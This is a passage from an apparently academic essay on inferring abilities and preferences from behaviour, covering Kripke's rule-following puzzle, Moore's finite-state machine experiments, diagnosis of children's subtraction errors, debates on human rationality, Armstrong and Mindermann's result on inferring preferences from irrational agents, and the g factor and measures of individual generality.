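Defenders of idealisation can also object that Kripke asks for more than scientists ever provide. Jerry Fodor pointed out that nobody knows everything that would happen if there were a perfectly ideal gas, yet the ideal gas laws are respectable science. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk 2010) reports the argument that no one can spell out what "other things being equal" means even in the simple claim that, other things being equal, current will flow if a conductor touches a live wire. If this vagueness ruled out a disposition to add, it would also rule out a live wire's disposition to pass current to a conductor.

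This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a complete description of the pupil's ideal conditions. But physicists choose their ideal laws because those laws, with corrections, predict what real gases do, whereas plus and a version of quus with a high enough threshold predict the same answers in every case anybody will ever observe. Psychologists who prefer plus must therefore rely on simplicity again, as scientists in other fields do whenever they extend a law beyond their data.

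Kripke's own solution is to stop looking for a fact about the individual alone. We credit someone with addition when her answers agree with ours often enough and her mistakes look like failures to carry out our procedure, unlike the answer 5 to 68 + 57. By this test Smith may well count as someone who adds badly. The standard that makes 28 an error then comes from the people who judge him, not from his answers or dispositions.

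### Moore's black boxes

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, published in 1956, Moore asked what an observer can learn about a machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. A finite-state machine has a finite number of internal states. Each state has an output, and a table lists which state comes next for every combination of state and input. The simplest interesting example has one button and one lamp:

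| State | Lamp | Next state after a press |
|---|---|---|
| A | off | B |
| B | on | A |

The machine starts in state A. An observer who presses the button four times sees the lamp go off, on, off, on, off, counting the reading before the first press. Now take a different machine with six states, which it goes through in order:

| State | Lamp | Next state after a press |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 2 |
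| 2 | on | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 |
| 4 | on | 5 |
| 5 | off | 6 |
| 6 | off | 6 |

After four presses, the second machine has given the same five readings as the first. The fifth press would turn the first machine's lamp on and leave the second machine's lamp off. An observer who presses the button five times can tell these two apart, but cannot rule out a third machine that first differs from the first machine on the sixth press. Even after a thousand presses, there is still a machine with 1,002 states that matches the first so far and differs on the next press.

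Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, there is a second machine that gives the same results but would give different ones in some further experiment. The theorem still holds if the observer has several copies of the machine and tests each in a different way, so restarting an emulation does not avoid the problem. The second machine is much like quus, except that it has real parts that make it behave differently.

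### When a finite experiment is enough

The observer can learn much more if she knows how many states the machine could have. Suppose she knows it has at most two. When she sees the lamp off and then on, she has found both. The first press takes the machine from the off state to the on state, and the second takes it back. She can now fill in the whole table, because a six-state machine is no longer possible.

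If the machine has at most six states, she needs six presses. These give her seven readings, so the machine must have visited at least one state twice. After the second visit, it can only repeat what it did after the first, so if the lamp has alternated throughout, it will always alternate.

Moore proved a general version of this result for machines whose next state never depends on chance. The observer must know the possible inputs and outputs and an upper limit on the number of states, and the machine must be able to get from any state to any other. Without this last condition, one input might put the machine in a state from which it can never return, and the observer would never learn what the other inputs would have done. People are like that in some respects. A teacher who shows the pupil that 263 and 68 do not make 205 cannot then find out what the pupil would have done without being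 shown, unless there is an emulation of the pupil to reset.

Even when the experiment succeeds, it identifies only the machine's behaviour. An outside observer cannot distinguish two states that would give the same outputs whatever inputs followed, so machines with different parts can respond identically to every test.

### Why a brain takes too long to test

The limit on states matters because only a finite number of a brain's states can affect what a person does. A brain has a finite number of parts, and random disturbances blur tiny differences between its states. We can therefore rule out any rival that would not fit inside a head. Shieber used a similar limit on storage to rule out Block's lookup machine.

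However, the limit is far too high to make identification practical. For a machine with $n$ states, $m$ possible inputs and $p$ possible outputs, Moore showed that an experiment of at most

$$\frac{n^{nm+2}\,p^{n}}{n!}$$

steps is enough. There are about $n^{nm}p^n/n!$ different machines to consider once we ignore the names of their states, and roughly $n^2$ steps are enough to eliminate each one. With ten states, two buttons and a lamp, the formula gives about $2.8\times10^{18}$ steps. At one press a second, that would take 90 billion years.

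Many machines need far fewer steps than this, but some small ones take a very long time. A lock with a ten-digit code needs only eleven states to track how much of the code someone has entered correctly. There are ten billion possible codes, so an observer who tries one every second may need more than three hundred years to find the right one. Until then, she cannot tell the lock from a box that never opens.

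Even if each of a brain's $10^{14}$ or so connections could only be on or off, the brain would have $2^{10^{14}}$ possible arrangements, a number with about thirty trillion digits. A person who lives eighty years has about two and a half billion seconds to answer questions. Nobody could test every possible state of her brain, even with copies of it, so no experiment can rule out an odd response that appears only after one particular sequence of events.

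If a teacher assumes that a pupil treats every column in the same way and remembers at most whether they have borrowed, a page of well-chosen subtractions will show which procedure the pupil follows, apart from slips. This inference depends mostly on the assumptions, which come from what psychologists and teachers know about how children subtract. Identifying a general intelligence in this way would require equally strong assumptions about how people solve problems of every kind, and nobody has a theory that detailed.

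### Whether there is anything to find

Both arguments use a rival that fits everything observed so far but would differ later. But Moore's two machines differ in an ordinary way, because one has two states and the other has six. The observer lacks information, which she might get from a longer experiment, a lower limit on the number of states, or opening the machines and counting their states.

Kripke's sceptic would accept all of that information and still ask what the pupil meant. The same question arises for the six-state lamp. If it stays off after the fifth press, it might be a faulty device meant to keep alternating, or a working device meant to stop after four presses. Its table is the same in either case. Kripke argues that we would have to ask the designer which was intended, so we cannot explain what a person means by comparing her to a machine that adds.

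Kripke's argument makes claims about general competence no less certain than other claims about what people mean. It applies equally to the pupil, her teacher and a professional mathematician, and Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". The problem of systematic error matters most for inferring ability from behaviour, because it remains even if we dismiss quus as absurd.

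## Whether errors can be told from abilities without a standard of correctness

Many children subtract by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whereas nobody really adds by quus. Since the 1970s, researchers have often worked out which wrong rule a particular child is following from little more than the child's answers. But the researchers already knew how to subtract, and it is not obvious how much their success depended on that.

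### Finding the rule behind the wrong answers

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that he did arithmetic at random. In one problem, he had to work out how far a family would have travelled by the end of a tour if they had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 to go. He correctly chose to add the numbers but answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher, who never saw his working, concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. Whenever a column came to ten or more, the boy wrote down the 1 he should have carried and forgot the other digit. So 5 + 8 gave him 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 gave 1 and 2 + 1 gave 3. He made the same mistake in multiplication.

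Another pupil added 328 and 917 and got 1,345, because he kept adding the 1 he had carried from the first column to every later column. Brown and colleagues suggest that a child might use his fingers to count what he carries and forget to fold them back down. In their experience, pupils are very good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

To find such a fault, the researchers write out the correct procedure as a set of small steps and look for a simple change that would produce the child's answers. Brown and Richard Burton published a fuller account of the method in 1978, and Burton later automated it in a program called Debuggy, which analysed the work of thousands of children. The program has to match every digit of a child's answers. VanLehn gives the example of a pupil who skips over a zero when she needs to borrow from it. This diagnosis predicts that she will get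 315 − 117 right but answer 98 to 305 − 117, which a teacher could not have predicted from knowing only that she had trouble with zeros.

*The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992; a different Burton) reports that programs of this kind could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children may have been making many slips, and others may have been following rules that the programs could not represent.

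Knowing subtraction helped the researchers find the wrong procedures, since most are small variations on the right one, and also let them judge that those procedures were wrong. Researchers can partly do without the first kind of help. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that works out from pupils' answers how they are combining basic skills, without a hand-written list of known faults. A visitor who had never heard of subtraction could in principle look for a short rule that fits a girl's exercise book, and would find "take the smaller digit from the larger" at least as easily as the correct rule. But the visitor could not tell from the book that one of these rules was a mistake.

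Large collections of data do not remove the need for a standard of correctness, because people usually set the standard before they collect the answers. Eedi's *What do 4 million students' responses tell us about mathematical understanding?* describes how the company, which sets multiple-choice questions in mathematics, matched 36,000 wrong options to the misconceptions behind them. For example, one option would attract a pupil who always subtracts the smaller number from the larger. The company then collected over four million answers. These could show how common each misconception was at different ages, but the company had already decided which options were wrong.

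### Rules that change between tests

Setting a child the same problem again does not reliably tell a slip from a systematic error, because children who follow a wrong rule often switch to a different one.

Brown and VanLehn offer an explanation. Suppose a pupil has never learned how to borrow from a zero. In 305 − 117, she has to take 1 from the 0 in the tens column, and she knows she can't. A computer program would stop there, but a child usually improvises. She might take the 1 from the 3 instead, which leads to 98. Or she might not take the 1 from anywhere, which leads to 198. If she remembers her solution until the end of the test but not until the next one, she will make one error throughout Monday's test and a different one throughout Thursday's. A child may even switch in the middle of a test, but Brown and VanLehn predicted that she would switch only between different ways round the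 same obstacle.

In 1980 they had only informal evidence for this, and their theory could generate just 21 of the 89 wrong procedures they knew of. VanLehn later counted the prediction as one of the theory's early successes. If the prediction is right, the girl consistently doesn't know what to do at one step, and her 98 and 198 both result from that. An observer who looked only for repeated answers could easily mistake them for slips. Our visitor might notice that the two procedures diverge at the same step, but would have no reason to think something was missing there.

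A child can also learn a wrong rule from examples that are all correct. VanLehn says that every subtraction course he knows of introduces borrowing with two-column problems, where the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one. A pupil who decides that it is always the leftmost will later answer 365 − 109 with 166 instead of 256. In a sample of 375 pupils with systematic errors, six did this. Their rule fitted the lessons they had been given and produced mistakes only on longer problems. The examples also fit the rule "always borrow from the tens column", yet VanLehn knows of no child who has adopted it. So children have an inductive bias of their own, but it does not always lead them to the rule the teacher intended.

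### Whether experiments can show that people reason badly

Everyone agrees on the answer to 205 − 68, but it is harder to agree on how people should reason about evidence and chance. In the 1970s, psychologists such as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported many experiments in which people seemed to break the rules of logic and probability in systematic ways. L. Jonathan Cohen replied in 1981 that no such experiment could show that ordinary people's competence in reasoning is faulty.

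Cohen began by asking where the rules of good reasoning come from. He thought a theory of good reasoning could ultimately be tested only against people's intuitions about which particular inferences are sound. A philosopher collects these intuitions and looks for the principles that best organise them, much as Chomsky does with speakers' judgements about sentences. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence in reasoning has to use the same intuitions and idealise them in the same way, so the two theories must agree. On his view, when people in an experiment give a wrong answer, the cause must be something other than faulty competence, such as a lapse of attention, a misleading question or a lack of mathematical training. The experimenter may also have chosen the wrong rule to mark them by.

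Cohen's argument does not imply that the subtraction pupil is right, because she has to be taught subtraction. It would apply only to reasoning that adults do without special instruction. Even there, it depends on the claim that people's intuitions, once thought through, support the rules we consider correct.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already published a counterexample in 1980, the gambler's fallacy. After a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, many people think that tails is now more likely. The chance of six heads in a row is 1 in 64 before the first toss, but after five heads the chance of a sixth is still 1 in 2. Some people still believe the fallacy after careful thought, and Stich and Nisbett found a nineteenth-century logic textbook that recommended it. If good reasoning were whatever survives such reflection, these people would be reasoning well. Stich and Nisbett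 were criticising the philosopher Nelson Goodman's account of justification, but the example works equally well against Cohen.

A defender of Cohen could say that the gamblers have not reflected long enough. Most of them also believe that earlier tosses do not affect the next one, and many would probably change their minds if someone pointed out that this conflicts with what they say about tails, or showed them the records of a few thousand tosses. But then someone has to decide, as with the emulated pupil, how much help is allowed before it becomes teaching. Stich and Nisbett preferred to defer to experts, which brings the standard in from outside. It is also unclear who counts as an expert, since whoever wrote that textbook presumably had some claim to be one.

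### What better reasoners do

Keith Stanovich and Richard West used differences between people to test whether errors in reasoning are only slips. Slips are irregular, so if they were the only errors, a student who made an error on one task should be no more likely than anyone else to make one on another. Stanovich and West gave American university students a range of reasoning problems and compared the results with their scores on the SAT, the college admissions test. On several tasks, including judging arguments and interpreting statistics, the correlations were between about 0.35 and 0.47, which slips alone could not have produced.

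Limits on memory and attention might explain some of the students' errors. If they explained everything except slips, however, students with equal ability should have differed only by chance. Stanovich and West found that, after accounting for ability, differences on one task still correlated with differences on others, and with how willing the students said they were to consider evidence against their own views. They concluded that some people depart from the norm because they reason worse than they are able to, and not just because of slips or limits. A correlation of 0.47 with ability accounts for only about 22% of the variation between students, so such departures could explain much of the rest.

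Stanovich and West also used the method to examine the norms. They treat it as evidence for the textbook answer if more able students tend to give it. On some problems, the more able students showed no such tendency. In one, students had to judge how likely it was that a taxi was blue, given the share of blue taxis in the city and the word of a fallible witness. Students who combined both by Bayes' rule did not have higher SAT scores than those who relied only on the witness. Perhaps the students understood the problem differently from the experimenters.

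This is a sensible way to find out which experiments deserve suspicion, but it still relies on a standard of correctness. SAT scores depend on someone having decided which answers are right, and the method treats agreement among high scorers as a sign of correctness. It would also miss an error that everyone makes equally, because a correlation requires people to differ. Because the correlations describe a population, they cannot show whether a particular student got the taxi problem wrong through haste, limited memory or a mistaken belief about evidence.

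### Assuming that people are reasonable

Some philosophers think that we cannot describe a person's beliefs unless we first assume that the person is mostly reasonable. Donald Davidson argued this from the case of a stranger whose language we don't know. We have to work out what her words mean and what she believes at the same time. If we allowed that nearly all her beliefs might be false, we could translate her words however we liked. Davidson concluded that we must interpret her as largely right about the world and largely consistent, which is known as the principle of charity.

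Daniel Dennett held a related view, that we predict what someone will do by working out what she ought to believe and want in her situation and expecting her to act accordingly. He knew that this breaks down when people make mistakes, and gave the example of a boy selling lemonade for 12 cents a glass. A customer hands him a quarter, and the boy gives back a dime and a penny, which is 11 cents instead of 13. The boy might believe that 25 − 12 is 11, that a dime and a penny make 13 cents, or that the customer gave him less than a quarter. Each belief would explain the change, but each should also show up in other things he says and does, and it may not. Dennett thought there might be no right answer about what the boy believes.

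In this case he may have given up too early. The work on subtraction suggests that if the boy sold fifty glasses, we could often find the rule he was following, though we might still not know how to express it as a belief. Presuming that the boy is generally reasonable does not help much with that, because that would be true whichever of the three mistakes he had made.

Resource-rational analysis, developed by Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and others, changes what counts as reasonable. Thinking takes time and effort, so a person should use the method $h$ that gives the best results after subtracting its cost:

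$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h}\;\bigl(\mathbb{E}[U(h)]-C(h)\bigr)$$

Here $U(h)$ is how good the result is and $C(h)$ is the time and effort the thinking takes. Suppose a pupil slips on one digit in fifty. About 6% of her three-digit answers will then contain a slip. If a right answer is worth one mark, and she could earn a tenth of a mark in the time it takes to check, she does better not to check. Taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column is much harder to defend. It saves a little effort but loses her nearly every mark on problems that need borrowing. It might just be worthwhile if she hardly ever met such problems.

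This is a fairer standard than one that ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, and it gives a reason to treat some errors as part of a good method. But the verdict depends on how much she values each mark and each minute, which is a fact about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that the approach might in theory explain many biases as the best use of limited thinking in some ancestral environment, but they doubt that anyone could do this in practice. They also object that it would wrongly assume that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

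### One behaviour, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann have a more basic result about inferring what people want. They describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her policy $\pi$ lists what she does in every situation. Her reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it. Her planner $p$ turns what she wants into what she does, so that $p(R)=\pi$, and it contains all her skill and biases. The observer has to find $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$. To make this as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more observation wouldn't help.

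Suppose the pupil answers 205 − 68 with 263 on paper but gets 137 when she can use coins. This table gives four explanations, with the reward for each answer:

| Explanation | 263 on paper | 137 on paper | 263 with coins | 137 with coins | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the right answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Best answer with coins, faulty rule on paper |
| She is fully rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Highest reward |
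| She is fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lowest reward |
| She has no preferences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fixed habit |

All four lead to 263 on paper and 137 with coins, but they differ greatly in what would help her. If the first is true, we should teach her to borrow. If the second is true, she already has what she wants. If the third is true, she would be best off writing 137 on paper and 263 when she has the coins.

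The general proof is that, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward, so no reward function conflicts with the evidence. An assistant that has to act without knowing the reward function therefore risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst loss possible.

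Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling all the rewards does not change what a rational person would do, but this ambiguity is harmless because the order of her preferences stays the same. Several reward functions may also fit what a rational person does in one setting, but we can often decide between them by observing her in others. The ambiguity in the table above is not harmless, and observing her in other settings would not resolve it, because we no longer assume that she is rational.

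### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, gives little reason to reject the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same measure of simplicity as Legg and Hutter, the length of the shortest program. Suppose the shortest program for any planner and reward that fit the pupil is a million bits long. Applying that planner to that reward gives her policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into one of the odd explanations, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. So each of the last three rows in the table needs at most slightly more than a million bits.

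A further rival comes from reversing the explanation we want. If $p$ and $R$ fit the pupil, define a new planner $-p$ that treats every reward as its opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

so a girl who hates right answers and pursues her aims backwards fits just as well. The reversal takes only a few extra instructions.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could always invent a language in which the intended explanation was a single symbol. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not help much, because the explanation without preferences runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring a simple planner or a simple reward function does not help either, because each of the odd explanations already has one or the other.

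So far, simplicity has not ruled out the odd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann think simplicity also counts against the intended explanation, though they argue for this rather than prove it. A full account of someone's biases must include many details. People will pay more for something if they have just been thinking about a large number, even an irrelevant one, and this effect appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of biases also depends on who gives it. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another, people disagreed about which of two choices between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People have also looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

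These arguments show only that the intended explanation is complex, but so is the pupil's behaviour. If people really do have wants and pursue them imperfectly, and the shortest program for their behaviour works the same way, then the odd explanations contain everything in the intended one plus a few extra instructions. A strict preference for the shortest program would then choose the intended explanation. Physicists could also split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways that add very little complexity, but they don't give up on simplicity because of this.

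A supporter of Armstrong and Mindermann can answer that the intended explanation contains more information than the behaviour, because it also specifies which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. If two computer files are compressed as far as possible, and one unpacks into a photograph while the other unpacks into the same photograph and a detailed map, the second must be larger unless there is some easy way to draw the map from the photograph. Similarly, the intended explanation must be longer than the behaviour alone unless there is some easy way to work out a person's mistakes from what she does.

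This answer is not conclusive, because the other side claims that there may be an easy way. If the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the person's wants and biases, specifying them adds no length. Nobody knows whether it does. A brain might have no separate part for wants, and the shortest description of it might not include wants or mistakes. So Armstrong and Mindermann have not established that simplicity favours the odd explanations.

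The point about reversal is harder to answer. In physics, adding two minus signs that cancel makes a theory longer, so we can ignore the result. But a program that searches for the lowest number is no longer than one that searches for the highest, and if we write the pupil's rewards as penalties from the start, neither version contains anything superfluous. Any difference of a bit or two in length would come from the programming language, which is a poor reason to decide that a child wants to get her sums wrong.

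Choosing between explanations that make the same predictions also matters more for preferences than it does in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. We can reject the angels as an unnecessary complication, but engineers who believed in them would make equally good predictions. With preferences, two explanations that predict the same behaviour can recommend opposite actions. A commenter on the essay gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day and never takes heroin. She might prefer to give up coffee and drink it out of weakness, or she might be happy on heroin and be making a mistake by not trying it. An AI system designed to help her would need to know which habit was the mistake, but her behaviour is the same in both cases.

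### What researchers assume in order to learn biases

People can judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation. Researchers who want a computer to make similar judgements have to supply some assumptions themselves.

The commonest is that people choose well on the whole but with some randomness. On this model, the odds of one action over another depend on the difference between their rewards:

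$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=e^{R(a)-R(b)}$$

The model can handle occasional slips. If a pupil writes 137 nineteen times and 263 once, the model assigns 137 a reward that is higher by $\ln 19$, or about 2.9. But if she has the faulty rule and writes 263 nineteen times and 137 once, the model assigns 263 the higher reward by the same margin, as if she preferred that answer. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes lead to wrong inferences in this way.

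In 2015 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman described a program that infers particular biases as well as preferences from people's choices. Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. She may be rational and have wanted a doughnut, or she may have wanted the café all along but given too much weight to a pleasure close at hand. The program uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations of preferences and biases her choices make likely. It can recognise temptation only because the researchers included that bias in the program, and it could not identify a bias they had left out.

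In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself, using a flexible neural network instead of a list of biases. They still needed a starting point. One option was to start with a nearly rational planner and let it adapt to the behaviour, which assumes that the person is closer to being rational than to being, say, anti-rational. Another was to train the planner on some tasks for which the researchers already knew what the person wanted. With the subtraction pupil, this would mean telling the computer, for a few problems, that she was trying to find the true difference. The computer could then learn how she goes wrong and apply this to other problems, provided she goes wrong in the same way there.

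Even knowing the bias may not be enough to infer what someone wants. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2024 that when people give too much weight to the near future, their behaviour generally fits several reward functions that would call for different actions, even if the observer knows exactly how they discount the future. So an assumption about how people choose can rule out the anti-rational pupil without settling what the actual pupil wants.

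### From what she wants to what she can do

The same construction works for abilities. Call the pupil's competence $c$, and let $d$ be whatever disturbs it, so that what she does is $d(c)$. For any competence, there is a disturbance that would turn it into her actual behaviour. We could say that she has mastered calculus but something always interferes, or that nothing interferes and she is perfectly competent at taking the smaller digit from the larger. The counterpart of the anti-rational agent is someone who gets all of a hundred true-or-false questions wrong. The odds against doing so by guessing are more than $10^{30}$ to 1, but this person may know every answer and be giving the opposite on purpose, or may have a hundred false beliefs.

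This matters less than it seems for slips and memory limits, because the full policy includes what the pupil writes when she is rested, has squared paper or tries the same problem again. We can look that up without splitting her behaviour into an ability and a disturbance. We have to choose the conditions, as with an emulation, but we don't have to know any arithmetic.

She still answers 263 after resting, so an observer who calls it an error needs a further premise, though not necessarily an arithmetical one. If she compares her answers on paper and with coins, and trusts the coins from then on, he could count 263 as her mistake by assuming that the answer she settles on has more authority than her earlier one. This is still a normative assumption, much like the one in Ku's proposal. It is easy to accept here because counting coins leaves little room for dispute, but it gives the wrong result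 for the gambler who still expects tails after seeing both sides of the argument.

How much this limits a claim about general intelligence depends on the kind of problem. For tasks such as writing a program that runs or finding the key that opens a lock, few people would dispute the assumption that success is the right standard. A standard is much harder to find for a question such as whether a war was just. Two people who disagree about the answer will also disagree about which of them is mistaken, and a record of everything they would both say, however long they reflected, would not by itself show who was right.

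## Whether one person's behaviour can show a general ability

Someone who has opened a lock, written a working program and subtracted correctly has tried only a few kinds of problem, and may or may not have an ability that carries over to others. The best-known evidence that abilities are correlated is the g factor, which comes from people's scores on different mental tests. But the g factor describes how people differ from one another, and it is hard to draw conclusions from it about any one person.

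### How psychologists derive the g factor

Suppose several hundred pupils take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, picture puzzles and repeating digits backwards. The correlation between two tests is 1 if the scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 if there is no such tendency. Here are some invented but realistic results:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
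| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digits | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904, and psychologists call it the positive manifold. He proposed that people differ in a single underlying quantity, g, which affects every test. If everything else that affects a score is specific to that test, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, where a test's loading $\lambda$ is its correlation with g. Nobody can observe g, but we can work out the loadings from the table. For vocabulary,

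$$\lambda_V^2=\frac{r_{VA}\,r_{VP}}{r_{AP}}=\frac{0.56\times0.48}{0.42}=0.64,$$

so the loading is 0.8. Similar calculations give 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for digits. If we use the digits test in place of the puzzles, vocabulary comes out at 0.8 again. Most tables of correlations would give conflicting answers, so this agreement is the reason to think that one factor is enough. Real tables fit less neatly, and psychologists usually add narrower factors, such as verbal or visual ability.

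A related method finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between pupils. In this table it captures 57%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40–60% as typical for human tests. He also reports that g factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with each other above 0.95, and that g strongly predicts success at school and work. g is therefore very well established as a statistic.

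### From a group to one person

If only the subtraction pupil takes the tests, we have four scores but can't calculate correlations between them, because that requires variation between people. We could use the loadings from the larger group to give her a g score, but, like an IQ, it would only describe how she compares with that group.

*Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a widely used intelligence test, points out that many psychologists treat g as a general ability inside each person that helps to produce their scores. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that the statistics do not support this view. The g factor is a latent variable, meaning that researchers infer it from other measurements instead of observing it. The model uses differences in g between people to explain differences in their scores, but it does not describe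 how any one person arrives at an answer. Similarly, cars that accelerate quickly tend to have good brakes and quiet cabins, because expensive cars have all three. A factor called "quality" would summarise these differences well, but it would not be a component inside each car that produces them.

To find out what varies together within a person, researchers have to test the same person repeatedly. In 2004 Peter Molenaar set out when this would give the same results as comparing people. Everyone must follow the same statistical model, and each person's average, variability and other statistical properties must stay constant over time. Children who are learning do not meet the second condition, and people who solve the same problems by different methods may not share a model. In Ellen Hamaker's example, people who type faster generally make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice,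 but someone who tries to type faster than usual makes more.

Suppose the pupil took all four tests every day for a hundred days. Her scores might fall together when she was tired, which would produce a positive manifold within one person. This would be evidence about tiredness, not about whether she has a general ability. An ability that helped her equally every day would not affect these correlations, because it would never vary. The same would be true of an emulation, however many times an experimenter ran it. An experimenter would learn more by setting the pupil many different kinds of problem and seeing which she can solve.

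Evidence about groups can still support a claim about one person if nothing about her affected which group she joined. Babies adopted into another country learn the language of their new family. Nobody matches them to families by their talent for a particular language, so we can be fairly confident that a child who speaks only English would have learned Korean if she had grown up in Korea. It is harder to infer that a plumber could have become a surgeon, because aptitude may have affected who took up which job.

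### A g factor without a general ability

Test scores can correlate positively without a general ability that varies between people. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that this could happen if each test drew on many small, unrelated processes and shared some of them with other tests. If two tests each use ten equally important processes and have five in common, their scores will correlate at 0.5.

In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed this idea into process overlap theory. They think the processes that tests share are mostly those that control attention and keep information in mind. A pupil who forgets the question halfway through will fail both a word problem and a picture puzzle, however good she is with words or pictures. On this theory, g summarises the scores but does not cause them. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* prefers process overlap partly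 because it is simpler and partly because it would be better for equity, but the benefit to equity is not evidence that the theory is true.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. They suggested that abilities help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more of an arithmetic lesson, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the levels that two abilities would reach on their own, and suppose that each point of one adds 0.3 points to the other. Their final levels are then

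$$x_1=K_1+0.3\,x_2,\qquad x_2=K_2+0.3\,x_1.$$

If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are unrelated and vary equally between children, the final levels still correlate at $2\times0.3/(1+0.3^2)$, or about 0.55. This is nearly the same as the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic in the table.

A single set of test results cannot easily decide between these theories, but they predict different patterns of growth. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* analysed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Mutualism predicts that a better vocabulary leads to faster growth in reasoning, and vice versa. Investment theory predicts that reasoning helps vocabulary but not the reverse, and a theory based on g alone predicts neither effect. The researchers found both effects, and the mutualism model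 fitted best. This is good evidence against the simplest version of g theory, though the study covers only two abilities on two occasions, and something the researchers did not measure, such as schooling, may have contributed. They also did not compare mutualism with process overlap.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reviews the objections to each side and concludes that all the explanations may be partly right. After a century of research, psychologists still do not agree on where g comes from or how it works in the brain. Critics of Thomson's theory, including Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, pointed out that scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, although the two tasks seem to need much the same processes. Process overlap can answer this objection, because reversing the digits takes more control of attention than repeating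 them.

If mutualism is largely right, a person can be versatile without any one mechanism causing it. Her abilities may have strengthened each other over twenty years. So evidence against g as a cause is not evidence that people lack general intelligence.

### Measuring one person's generality

In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure that can describe a single person without comparing her with anyone else. They separate capability, the difficulty of the problems she can solve, from generality, how consistently she solves everything up to that difficulty. Someone who solves all the easy problems and none of the hard ones is very general but not very capable.

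Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of problems of difficulty $h$ that she solves. Her capability is the area under this curve,

$$\Psi=\int\psi(h)\,dh.$$

Let $H$ be the average difficulty of the problems she solves. If she solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it, $H$ is exactly half of $\Psi$. Her spread measures how far she departs from this pattern, and her generality is its reciprocal:

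$$S=\sqrt{\Psi\,(2H-\Psi)},\qquad \text{generality}=\frac{1}{S}.$$

Suppose two pupils, Ana and Ben, each attempt ten problems at each of four levels of difficulty, and we treat each level as a band one unit wide. Five of the ten problems at each level are about numbers and five are about shapes. Ben solves all the number problems and none of the shape problems.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Capability | Spread | Generality |
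|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Ana and Ben both solve twenty problems and have the same capability, but Ana is about three times as general. Ben's specialisation makes him fail easy problems, so the measure detects it without anyone sorting the problems by subject. The researchers also use a scale from −1 to 1, on which 0 means someone does equally well at every level of difficulty. Ana scores 0.9 and Ben scores 0.

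The researchers gave 496 people 23 mazes of varying difficulty. The average generality was 0.31, and about 13% of people scored below 0, meaning their successes were weighted towards the harder mazes. No single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation between people, yet some individuals were very general. Some members of a group can therefore be highly general even when the group's common factor is weak.

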